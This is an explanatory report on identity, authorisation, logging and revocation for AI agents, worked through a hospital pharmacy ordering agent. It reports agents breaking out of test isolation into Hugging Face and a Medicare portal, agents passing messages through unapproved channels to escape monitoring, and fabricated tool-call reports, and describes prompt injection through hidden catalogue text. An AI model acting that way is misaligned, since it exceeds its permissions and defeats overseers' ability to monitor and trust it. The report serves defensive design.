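On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises their main demands:

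- Each agent has its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for, and others can trace it to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal and temporary, and the organisation can withdraw it.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what the agent may do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- A log that the agent can't alter records its actions and reveals any tampering.

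NIST addresses the confused deputy problem by combining four of the tenets: delegation, minimal access, rules kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that don't vary between runs. These would block most of the hidden instructions in the pharmacy example, but the request for unneeded insulin could satisfy all four.

The October documents use the term "super intelligence" where the February paper used "artificial intelligence". Biometric Update attributes this to an executive order of September 2026 that requires federal agencies to use the new term. The project's page is now titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The tenets still cover the same kinds of agents as before, including one that reorders medicines, and are not limited to systems more intelligent than people.

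NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Some agent-specific standards are still at an early stage. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* cites an Internet-Draft on authenticating and authorising AI agents, but notes that it is an individual submission, not a standard. NIST plans to try out the tenets in demonstrations for enterprises and consumers, then publish a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratory.

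## How websites and merchants recognise authorised agents

The wholesaler can check a delegation token because the hospital already has an account there. Most websites have no such arrangement with the agents that visit them, so they have to judge from the request whether the visitor is a person, an agent they want to serve, or a program posing as either.

### Names and network addresses

A web request usually includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the visiting program. The program's operator can put anything there, so a fraudster's program can use the name of the hospital's agent. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that even an honest agent may need to give the name of the Chromium browser it works through so that pages display properly, although its operator wants sites to tell it apart from other visitors.

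An IP address is harder to fake, but for an agent on a rented server it identifies only the cloud company. The hospital could publish a list of the addresses it uses, but little links the list to whoever is actually renting the servers. The hospital could also buy its own block of addresses, but that would be slow and expensive, and the block might have a bad reputation from its previous owner.

A shared secret, such as an API key, works between partners like the hospital and the wholesaler. It is impractical for an agent that visits thousands of sites, since its operator would have to arrange a secret with each one and replace any that leaked.

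### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that puts a digital signature on each request. Meunier works at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, and Major works at Google. If the pharmacy's agent used their design to order from the wholesaler's website, the exchange would go like this:

1. The hospital creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory, a short file at a standard place on its own website.
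2. The agent prepares the order and signs chosen parts of the request with the private key.
3. The agent adds three lines to the request: the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the web address of the directory.
4. The wholesaler fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. The wholesaler picks out the key that the request names, then checks the signature and the expiry time.
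6. If everything matches, the wholesaler files the request under the directory's address. It can then serve, slow down or block all requests from that address.

The signature could cover these parts, with invented entries:

| Part | Entry | Does the draft require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Site | wholesaler.example | Yes, or the full address of the page |
| Directory | hospital.example | Yes |
| Signing time and expiry | 9:00 to 9:01 | Yes; the draft recommends at most 24 hours |
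| Key identifier | Hash of the public key | Yes |
| Action and page | Submit an order on the orders page | No |
| Hash of the order | 7be1f0 | No |
| Fresh random number | 52c9a4 | No |

If the agent signs only the required parts of a request, the signature isn't tied to any particular order. Anyone who captures the request could attach its signature to an order for different goods, and a wholesaler would accept that order until the signature expired. Meunier and Major left the hash optional because most automated requests only read pages, and computing a hash would slow down programs that send large files. A site can ask the agent for a new signature that covers more, so the wholesaler should insist on the hash for every order.

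The wholesaler must also check that the key came from the directory named in the request. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key at fraud.example and the wholesaler saves a copy. The fraudster then signs an order with that key but names hospital.example as the directory. If the wholesaler's software looks up keys only by their identifier, it will find the fraudster's key, accept the signature and attribute the order to the hospital. The hospital couldn't notice or stop this, because nobody would have contacted its directory.

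### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at the hospital's address signed those parts of the request. Because the directory is at a reserved place on the website, whoever controls hospital.example vouches for the key. In practice, the wholesaler can usually tell from this which organisation is responsible for the agent. But Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster with a look-alike domain can produce valid signatures for it, and an operator with a bad record can move to a new one.

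The signature also contains no evidence of the user's consent. This is a bigger problem for consumer agents than for the pharmacy. When a company's shopping agent signs a request, the key belongs to the company, and the shop can't tell which of the company's users sent the agent. Meunier and Major forbid keys tied to individual people, because sites could use them to track those people.

One request can carry several signatures, for example when an agent works through a remote browser that another company runs. The browser's signature shows that the browser passed on a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent had permission to use the browser or that the user had agreed to anything.

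A failed check doesn't prove fraud either. If the hospital's website is down, the wholesaler can't fetch the key, and the draft advises treating the request as unverified rather than invalid. An unsigned request gives the wholesaler no information about the sender, not even whether it is a program.

### Standards status and adoption

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up a working group for Web Bot Auth in October 2025. The group's charter, included in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, set April 2026 as the date for submitting the main specifications for approval, but the group missed that date. Meunier and Major's proposal, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), only became a working-group draft on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's record, so the details could still change.

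The charter covers websites meant mainly for people and excludes interfaces built for programs. It therefore fits the wholesaler's online shop better than a direct link between the two companies' ordering systems. The tokens described earlier are the more natural choice for that link.

Adoption is hard to judge. In their August version, Meunier and Major mention public implementations and a demonstration server, but they don't count the sites that check signatures or the agents that send them. They acknowledge that most web requests carry no signature. An unofficial guide, *web-bot-auth*, reports that Cloudflare's firewall already checks these signatures but ignores the random numbers. The guide recommends that signatures expire after about a minute. If Cloudflare does ignore the random numbers, a captured signature could be reused within that minute.

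### Adding the user's consent

A merchant that sees only a customer's login can't tell who instructed the agent. Biometric Update's *Indicio* gives the example of an agent that spends 120,000 of a traveller's frequent-flyer miles overnight, perhaps for her husband or an intruder. Several newer protocols are designed to provide evidence of who gave the instructions.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has approved. The version that Google announced in September 2025 has three kinds:

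- An intent mandate sets conditions for a later purchase, such as the type of product and the highest price.
- A cart mandate records the user's approval of exact goods at an exact price.
- A payment mandate informs the payment network that an agent took part.

A cart mandate is stronger evidence of consent because the user saw the order itself, but she has to be available to sign it. An intent mandate lets the agent buy while she is away. Like a delegation token, it doesn't stop a manipulated agent from making a bad purchase that meets all the conditions.

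Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It adapts the kind of signed web requests used in Web Bot Auth to shopping, so that a merchant can recognise an agent that Visa has accepted and see whether it is browsing or paying. The request can also include details that help the merchant recognise the customer. A merchant who relies on the protocol is trusting Visa's vetting of the agent. The signature alone doesn't show that the customer wanted a particular order.

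In June 2026, the identity company Proof launched x401, a protocol that lets a website state what proof it requires. Help Net Security's *Proof's x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* lists age, membership, links to an organisation and authority to sign among the things a site could ask for. The agent presents a credential and an authorisation, and the site checks who issued the credential, what it certifies, and whether the authorisation covers the action. Each site decides which issuers to accept. The user can prove a single fact, such as being over a certain age, without revealing the rest of her identity record.

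Proof claims that x401 completes the "missing link" between agents' payments and people's identities. The company also sells digital identities that would satisfy x401 requests, so it has an interest in saying so. Circle, which issues a digital currency, calls itself an early adopter, but the announcement gives no figures for use. (The similarly named x402 is a separate protocol for making payments over the web.)

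Trevor Butterworth of Indicio, another identity company, argues that AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent cover authorisation but don't independently establish the identity of the person behind the agent. Indicio sells a product for this purpose, but the distinction is sound because a signature on a mandate doesn't by itself show who holds the key.

Recognising an authorised agent is harder for a wholesaler whose customer is an organisation. A World Bank report, as summarised by Biometric Update, found that national identity systems are good at confirming who approved an agent's action. Proving that an agent represents a company, and that the action falls within its authority, still needs work.

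These protocols may converge. Google and Mastercard have donated theirs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, and Proof plans to submit x401 there too.

### One pharmacy order through the layers

Suppose the pharmacist signs an intent mandate at 8:00 for up to €3,000 of antibiotics, payable with the hospital's Visa card. At 9:00 the agent finds that the pharmacy needs 40 packs. The wholesaler sends a signed offer of €60 a pack, and the agent submits an order for €2,400. If the two sides used all four protocols, they could check and keep the following:

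| Layer | What the wholesaler checks | What the wholesaler keeps | What the hospital keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The signature covers this order and matches a key at hospital.example | The signed request and a dated copy of the directory | The request as sent, and a record of the key in use |
| x401 | An issuer it accepts confirms that the agent may act for the hospital | The issuer, the confirmed facts and the time | A record of what the agent disclosed |
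| AP2 | The pharmacist's mandate covers the goods, the price and the date | The mandate | The mandate and the wholesaler's signed offer |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa recognises the agent | The signed payment request and Visa's reply | The payment confirmation |

This combination is only an example. A hospital that pays by monthly invoice wouldn't need the Visa layer, and the wholesaler might replace x401 with its own customer records.

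If hidden text in a catalogue made the agent order 60 packs, the Web Bot Auth signature would still be valid, because the right agent would have signed the order. The wholesaler would reject the order at the AP2 check, because the €3,600 total exceeds the mandate's limit. Each layer protects against a different mistake, so a merchant that checks only the agent's signature is not protected against the mistakes the other layers cover.

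The records matter if the hospital later denies placing the order. By then it may have replaced its key and removed the old one from the directory. The wholesaler's saved copy of the directory is some evidence that the old key was the hospital's, but the wholesaler could have invented it. Any signatures on the directory are made with the keys it lists, and only the encrypted connection used for the download tied those keys to hospital.example. An outsider can't inspect that connection afterwards. The mandate is better evidence if an independent issuer's certificate ties the pharmacist's key to her and the hospital.

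The hospital needs evidence too. If the wholesaler charges €80 a pack, the hospital can produce the signed offer of €60. Blackburn and colleagues also propose keeping the version of the rules used for each decision, and recording any later return or dispute in a new entry linked to the original. A reviewer could then see whether an order was within the limits that applied that day, even if the hospital has since changed them.

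### Companies that block agents and companies that accept them

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced that it would restrict unauthorised personal AI agents on its website and app and through travel agencies. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that the airline warned customers they could reveal private data by giving AI assistants their logins. It also warned that an assistant might make unwanted purchases, alter a customer's account or spend her frequent-flyer miles. United also argued that an agent can't make the required check-in declaration that a passenger's bags contain no banned items.

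According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, the new rules require an agent to have United's prior written permission, even if the traveller supervises it. United says it will cancel, without notice, bookings that break the rules, but will honour those made before 11 November. Ordinary browsers, search engines and accessibility tools are exempt. The exemption for accessibility tools could be hard to apply, since an AI assistant that fills in forms for a blind traveller is arguably both an accessibility tool and an agent.

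Delta Air Lines lets agents book through customers' own accounts and holds the customers responsible for supervising and authorising the transactions, Biometric Update reports. This is convenient, but it relies on shared logins, which have the drawbacks described earlier. Some newer tools make sharing less risky. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes one from the password manager 1Password, which asks the user for approval and then fills in her password. The company says the tool never shows the password to the AI model. That would address United's concern about exposed passwords, but the airline would still see an ordinary login.

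Amazon has blocked Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026, while Walmart has partnered with Meta to work with it (The Paypers' *United Airlines restricts AI agents over security risks*). Southwest Airlines lets customers search for its flights within ChatGPT, but they complete the purchase on Southwest's website.

Better identification would remove only some of the reasons for blocking agents. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he didn't want to "create another middleman", an objection that applies however well an agent identifies itself. JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines worry that AI intermediaries could eventually demand payment, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents*. Searches by agents also cost airlines money, whether or not the agents sign their requests.

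AI agents seem to account for few transactions so far. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween and attributed 500 food orders and four rides to AI agents, or fewer than two in a million. The true number could be higher, because an agent that uses a customer's login may look like the customer.

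For the same reason, a ban is hard to enforce. Researchers are looking for ways to recognise agents that don't identify themselves. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI tools visited specially built websites, and researchers collected and analysed the technical fingerprints the tools left. The Web Bot Auth working group excludes recognising such agents from its remit, so its standard will help United admit agents it has approved but won't help it find the rest.

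### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has gone to court over an agent that didn't identify itself. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop at her direction. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

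Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. It also complained that Comet made shopping on its site worse and created privacy risks. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon also argued it has to filter out AI visits before it charges advertisers.

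The two courts that have considered the case disagreed. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity from using the assistant on customers' Amazon accounts. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding of strong evidence that Perplexity accessed the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On that view, a customer's permission isn't enough to authorise an agent that the shop has refused.

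The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended this order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August 2026. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the Act applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site, according to the opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Because the assistant works this way and depends on the user's directions, the judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. Perplexity itself therefore probably doesn't "access" them in the legal sense.

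The appeals court settled the temporary ban but not the lawsuit, which it sent back to the district court. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* notes that the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and did not decide whether agents' makers could be liable under other laws. The decision doesn't require Amazon to serve agents, and Amazon's block on Muse suggests it will keep using technical means to exclude them.

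The central question in the dispute was who was accessing Amazon's computers, so it gives little guidance on whether an agent must identify itself. The reasoning also may not apply to an agent like the pharmacy's, which runs on a rented server and can place orders when nobody is watching. Comet's assistant, by contrast, works in a browser on the customer's own computer while she directs it.

### Gatekeepers and unsigned visitors

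Critics of signed requests fear that a few infrastructure companies will decide which agents can use the web. A website can leave signature checks to the company that delivers its pages, and many sites share the same company, so one company's default setting can affect a large part of the web. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) puts Cloudflare's share of global internet traffic at over 16%. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages for AI companies, by default unless a site chose to admit them.

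The same companies are shaping the standards. Employees of Cloudflare and Google wrote the Web Bot Auth draft, and the foundation that manages x402 counts Cloudflare, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Visa and Mastercard among its leading members. A central list of approved agents would create further risks. Indicio points out that the list's operator could see every transaction and charge for each check, and that an outage would stop every agent on the list.

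Websites have a reason to block crawlers. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler read about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site. The ratio was 1,700 to 1 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 to 1 for Anthropic's. These figures come from Cloudflare, which sells tools for controlling bots. They cover programs that collect text, so they don't justify blocking a shopping agent that brings a paying customer.

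Supporters reply that anyone with a website can publish a key, without registering with Cloudflare or asking each site first. The signing method is therefore open, but sites can still restrict which signers they accept. A small company's agent can have a valid signature and still be blocked because a site doesn't recognise the company's domain.

The other concern is visitors who don't sign their requests, including most people, as well as researchers and hobbyists who run their own programs. Meunier and Major write that their protocol gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently, but they leave the decision to each site. At present, a shop that blocked every unsigned request would lose nearly all its customers. If most browsers and agents signed their requests, it would lose far fewer, so wider adoption of the standard could leave unsigned visitors less protected from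 being blocked.

Signing also reduces visitors' privacy somewhat. The ban on keys tied to individuals does little for somebody who runs an agent at home and publishes its key on a personal website. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose an alternative that would let sites separate wanted from unwanted traffic and limit the number of requests without linking each request to a particular sender. The agenda for the working group's July 2026 meeting allots 40 minutes to this proposal, the same as to the signed version (IETF, 2026). Anonymous authentication could suit a program that only reads pages, but not one that orders prescription drugs.

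The compromise Chan and colleagues suggest for agents without IDs would also work here. The wholesaler could let unsigned visitors read its public catalogue at a limited speed and require a signature and a mandate only when an agent submits an order.

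## Logging, revoking and retiring deployed systems

An agent that passes every check today could later have its key stolen, or keep its permissions for a year after the pharmacy stops using it. To deal with either problem, the hospital has to know which agents it runs, what they have done and how to stop them.

### An inventory of agents

The starting point is a list with one entry for each agent. The pharmacy's entry could look like this, with invented details:

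| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | pharmacy-orders-4 |
| Owner | The head pharmacist; her deputy when she is away |
| Model | Hash of the compressed file |
| Parent model | The publisher's version 2.1, with the hashes of its weight files |
| Permissions | Listed medicines, no opioids; €3,000 an order, €5,000 a day |
| Credentials | Who issued each one, and which services accept it |
| Location | The rented server, and the host's emergency number |
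| Logs | Where the hospital keeps them, and for how long |
| End date | 30 April, unless the owner renews it |

The inventory entry needs the hashes of both the compressed file and the publisher's original. If the publisher announces a flaw in version 2.1, a search for the original's hash will then find the compressed file too. The end date means somebody has to decide whether the pharmacy still needs the agent. Without one, the agent can easily keep running after everyone who knows its purpose has left.

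Few organisations seem to keep such a list. In Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report*, only 21% had a complete and current inventory of their agents and the tools connected to them. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit, found that 82% of enterprises had agents they didn't know about. Akto sells security software, and according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, the security company Token Security commissioned the alliance's survey of 418 IT and security professionals.

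### Where the figures on shared keys come from

The most quoted figures on agent identity are that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities and 45.6% run them on shared keys. Otsuka and colleagues take both from Gravitee's 2026 report. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, paid for the research. According to its *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, the polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 750 technology managers, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK.

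Other accounts of the figures don't quite match. The Nexus Guard, in *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials. Only 21.9% Have Their Own Identity*, mentions over 900 respondents and attributes the figures to a different company's report. It also describes the 45.6% as the share of technical teams that use shared keys when one agent logs in to another. Otsuka and colleagues present the two figures as parts of one whole, with inherited human logins making up the rest. If The Nexus Guard is right, the figures measure different things and shouldn't be added together.

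A second survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent*, similarly found that 43% of organisations relied on shared service accounts for agents, while 52% used workload identities, such as certificates issued to running programs.

Shared keys are probably common, but the exact percentages deserve little weight, because surveys of this kind disagree widely even on simpler questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, reported that 47% of organisations had an agent-related security incident in the past year. The survey for Token Security put the share at 65%. Gravitee's press release on CIO Dive (2026) reported 88%, but that figure included incidents that firms only suspected.

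### What a log entry should contain

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a log format for agents that write software. Each session has its own log, which records the program the agent ran in, the model requested and the model actually used. It also lists every prompt, tool call and reply in order, with times. When the work is finished, the system signs a statement that links the session logs to the result by their hashes and names an accountable owner. Both authors work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing programs, and they don't report any use of the system in operation.

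The same idea suits the pharmacy, where the result is an order instead of a piece of code. An entry for the 9:00 order of antibiotics might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 5,212; 9:00:41 |
| Instance | pharmacy-orders-4:a61f |
| Model expected, model used | The same hash for both |
| Instructions | Hash of the version approved on 2 November |
| Read beforehand | Stock table and wholesaler's offer, with their hashes |
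| Permission | The pharmacist's mandate, signed at 8:00 |
| Action | Order 40 packs for €2,400 |
| Result | Accepted, with the wholesaler's order number |
| Previous entry | Its hash |

The list of what the agent read is the field most likely to be missing from an ordinary log, and the most useful one after a prompt injection. If the hospital finds hidden instructions in a catalogue, it can look up every order the agent placed after reading it. The log should also record requests that the agent's limits blocked, since even a failed attempt to buy morphine is a warning.

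The software that carries out tool calls should write the log entries, because a model's account of its actions can be false. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review that found "tool-call spoofing" in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### Chained hashes

An insider who can edit the log could remove an embarrassing order. Chaining makes this visible. Each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

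hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entry i)

A toy hash function shows the effect. It multiplies the previous hash by 5, adds the number of packs ordered, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts at 7, and the insider later changes the second order from 25 packs to 15.

| Entry | Packs | Hash | Packs after the change | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 75 | 40 | 75 |
| 2 | 25 | 12 | 15 | 2 |
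| 3 | 60 | 23 | 60 | 70 |

If the insider changes only the order, its stored hash of 12 no longer fits. But he could recompute the later hashes too, and the false log would then be consistent. The hospital therefore has to deposit the latest hash with somebody he can't influence, such as an auditor or a public transparency log. The auditor has 23 on file, the altered log ends in 70, and the change comes to light. (A real log needs a hash like SHA-256, since adding 97 packs to an order would fool the toy one.)

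With hourly deposits, the insider can still rewrite any entry made since the last deposit. The hospital also can't recover a deleted entry from its deposited hash. To be able to recover entries, it has to send full copies of them to an outside log, which then contains sensitive information about its purchases.

### Actions that leave no entry

An intact hash chain proves only that nobody changed the entries in it. Suppose the pharmacy's agent normally orders through a gateway that records each request, but finds that its server can also reach the wholesaler's website directly. An order placed that way never enters the log, and every hash still matches. Kainan and Hershman similarly point out that signatures don't show that a record is complete or true.

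In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents used an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing software packages, to exchange messages they weren't supposed to share. Somebody who monitored only the approved channels would have missed these messages.

The hospital can reduce the risk by blocking every connection from the agent's server except the one through the gateway. It can also refuse to act on anything without a record. Kainan and Hershman put this check outside the agent's environment, so a change with missing evidence can't go into use. For the pharmacy, the hospital's payment office could refuse any invoice with no matching log entry.

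The hospital can also check its log against other organisations' records. If the log shows 212 orders in a month and the wholesaler sends 214 invoices, two orders came by another route or from someone else with the agent's key. This comparison works only with companies the hospital knows it deals with. It also gets harder when an agent delegates to agents in other organisations, because no standard makes their logs compatible, as Otsuka and colleagues note.

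### Three ways to withdraw a credential

Suppose a thief copies the agent's access token and its key as soon as the token is issued, then sends 30 requests a minute. He can send 30 × 60 = 1,800 requests if the token lasts an hour, or 30 × 5 = 150 if it lasts five minutes. If he steals it at a random moment, he can send half as many on average. The daily spending counter still applies, so a longer token lifetime mostly lets him read more prices and past orders.

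Short expiry is the simplest form of revocation, because the issuer only has to stop renewing the token. It also limits the damage from a stolen token before anyone notices the theft. But a thief who controls the agent's server may be able to keep renewing the token until the hospital tells the issuer to stop.

With a status list, every credential has a number, and the issuer publishes a signed list of the numbers it has withdrawn. The wholesaler downloads a new copy at intervals. With immediate notices, the issuer sends a message to everyone who accepts the credential. This is easy if the agent deals with one wholesaler, but much harder if it is a shopping agent that visits thousands of sites.

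The table is based on the assumptions that the hospital discovers the theft after 20 minutes, the wholesaler downloads the list every 10 minutes, a notice takes 10 seconds to arrive, and the thief can't renew the token.

| Method | Longest access | Most requests | Cost in availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour expiry alone | 60 minutes | 1,800 | A long failure at the issuer stops the agent |
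| Five-minute expiry alone | 5 minutes | 150 | Even a short failure at the issuer stops the agent |
| One-hour expiry and a status list | 30 minutes | 900 | If the list is unavailable, the wholesaler must refuse honest agents or risk accepting stolen tokens |
| One-hour expiry and a notice | 20 minutes, 10 seconds | 605 | A false alarm stops an honest agent almost at once |

If the pharmacy's agent renews its token halfway through the token's life, a one-hour token always has at least 30 minutes left, so a 30-minute failure at the issuer interrupts nothing. A five-minute token would expire within five minutes of the failure, leaving the agent unable to order for at least 25 minutes. It would also need 576 renewals a day instead of 48. The five-minute token still seems the better choice here, because a pharmacy can usually wait half an hour to restock and a pharmacist can order urgent medicines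 herself. Revocation notices are a useful addition, but if one gets lost, only the token's expiry time protects the wholesaler.

Woollacott reports in *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* that organisations most commonly stop an agent by disabling its identity or revoking its tokens (49%), while 42% shut down the environment where it runs. Shutting down the server doesn't stop a thief who has copied the token to another machine. Revoking a key that several agents share stops all of them, so if six hospital agents use the same key, staff may hesitate to revoke it while a thief keeps using it.

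None of these methods starts automatically when prompt injection takes over an agent, because nothing has been stolen and the authorised agent still holds the token. Otsuka and colleagues want unusual behaviour to trigger revocation automatically. But this could also cut off an agent that is acting legitimately, such as one placing a sudden large order for antivirals that a pharmacy needs at the start of a flu outbreak.

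### The Medicare breach

Revocation can help only after someone notices an incident and traces it to an agent. An Australian case from 2026 shows how slow this can be. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an unreleased agent to research public medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, where it read some of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

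The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, OpenAI's discovery of it to August, and its email to the government to 10 September, 84 days after the access. The tabled documents use Australian time, which puts the access early on 19 June and makes the gap 83 days.

| Stage, in Australian time | Length | Main cause of the delay |
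|---|---|---|
| Access to OpenAI's internal record, 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Nobody had noticed |
| Internal record to email, 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI was checking the facts |
| Email to the Prime Minister's office, 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The email went to a public inbox, and staff had to confirm the flaw |

OpenAI had the records it needed from the start, and found the breach by going back over billions of test and training runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October the company was using around 7,000 GPUs to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of over $500,000 a day. A short list of the outside addresses each agent contacted, with an alarm for unexpected ones, would probably have shortened the first 54 days, while more logging would hardly have helped.

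Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours. This is only one case, based on the company's own account, and by then OpenAI had strong reasons to report quickly.

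Missing records had little to do with the 29-day delay that followed. OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A good log might have sped up that work, but Kwon conceded that the company should have sent a warning with partial information, which a reporting deadline would have forced it to do. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that AI companies could still choose whether to report such breaches, and that the government plans to make reporting compulsory. The official recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits.

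An up-to-date list of emergency contacts could have saved part of the last nine days. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't see the email for almost 36 hours and took the portal offline on 15 September.

Several other safeguards would have made little difference. The agent got in without an account or password, so the portal had no credential to revoke. Chained hashes wouldn't have shortened the delay, because altered logs didn't cause it, but they could make OpenAI's statement about patient records easier to verify. Services Australia could have used a signed identifier on the agent's requests to find out whom to call, but only if its staff had noticed the intrusion. Kwon agreed that without OpenAI's email they might never have discovered it.

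### Retiring an agent

The Medicare portal was an old system that was still online. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform after the breach. An old agent is a similar risk, with the added problem that it may still have permission to spend money. When the pharmacy's agent reaches its end date, the hospital should:

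1. Stop giving it tasks, and have a pharmacist take over any open orders.
2. Withdraw its credentials and permissions everywhere the inventory lists them, along with those of any helpers linked to it.
3. Shut down every running copy and erase the private keys, including those in backups.
4. Try an old credential with the wholesaler to make sure it no longer works.
5. Mark the inventory entry as retired, with the date and the name of whoever did the work.

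The hospital should withdraw the agent's credentials before shutting down its copies, because someone could restart a forgotten copy from a backup. It should keep the agent's inventory entry, because a later investigator may need to know that the agent existed.

The hospital also needs to keep the logs, the compressed model, the instructions and the public keys, or nobody will be able to check an old signature or replay a disputed order. The Medicare case suggests keeping logs for a long time. Services Australia compared its own logs with OpenAI's account about three months after the access. If it had deleted its logs after 60 days, it would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agent did.

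### Withdrawn models and downloaded weights

Sometimes the hospital has to replace an agent's model but keep the agent. Suppose the publisher finds a dangerous flaw in version 2.1 and releases version 2.2. The inventory shows which agents use a copy of the old version. The hospital compresses the new version, tests it, signs it and gives the agent a new system identifier. It also has to update the expected hash in its attestation check and set its software to reject version 2.1, because the publisher's signature on the old files is still valid.

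A company that runs its model only on its own servers can withdraw a version for everyone by switching it off. But customers then can't replay old orders on that version unless the company keeps a copy for investigations.

Nobody can do the same with weights that people have downloaded. The file works without contacting the publisher, and anyone who has it can copy it. Removing it from Hugging Face stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies, such as the 40 or so downloads of PoisonGPT. A list of banned hashes helps organisations that choose to check it, but compressing or fine-tuning the model gives it a new hash.

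A publisher could keep more control by encrypting the weights and giving the key only to servers that pass hardware attestation. It could then withhold the key to a withdrawn version, but the model would no longer be open-weight, and anyone who had extracted the weights from a server could keep using them. With an open-weight model, the publisher can only announce the flaw and hope users replace their copies. The hospital can keep version 2.1 off its own servers, and the wholesaler can refuse orders from agents that use it, but anyone with a copy can still run it at home.

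## Who issues identities and keeps the registers

When the wholesaler checks the certificate of the pharmacy's agent, it relies on whoever issued that certificate. Governments have also begun to set up registers of AI systems and the companies behind them. These institutions do different jobs, and a customer could easily mistake an entry in a register for proof of something else. The jobs are:

- registering a system, which records that it exists and who answers for it
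- approving its deployment, which means assessing the system and deciding that people may use it
- vouching for its operator, for example by certifying that a key belongs to the hospital
- auditing the voucher, to find out whether the issuer checks its applicants and guards its own keys

A clerk can register a system without examining it, and an issuer can confirm a hospital's name without knowing whether the hospital's agent can read a stock table.

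### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires a database of AI systems for certain high-risk uses, such as education, policing and the management of workers. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must register itself and the system before doing so, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. The provider must register a system on the Act's list even if it concludes that the system isn't high-risk. Public bodies must also register their use of a listed system, but a private hospital wouldn't have to.

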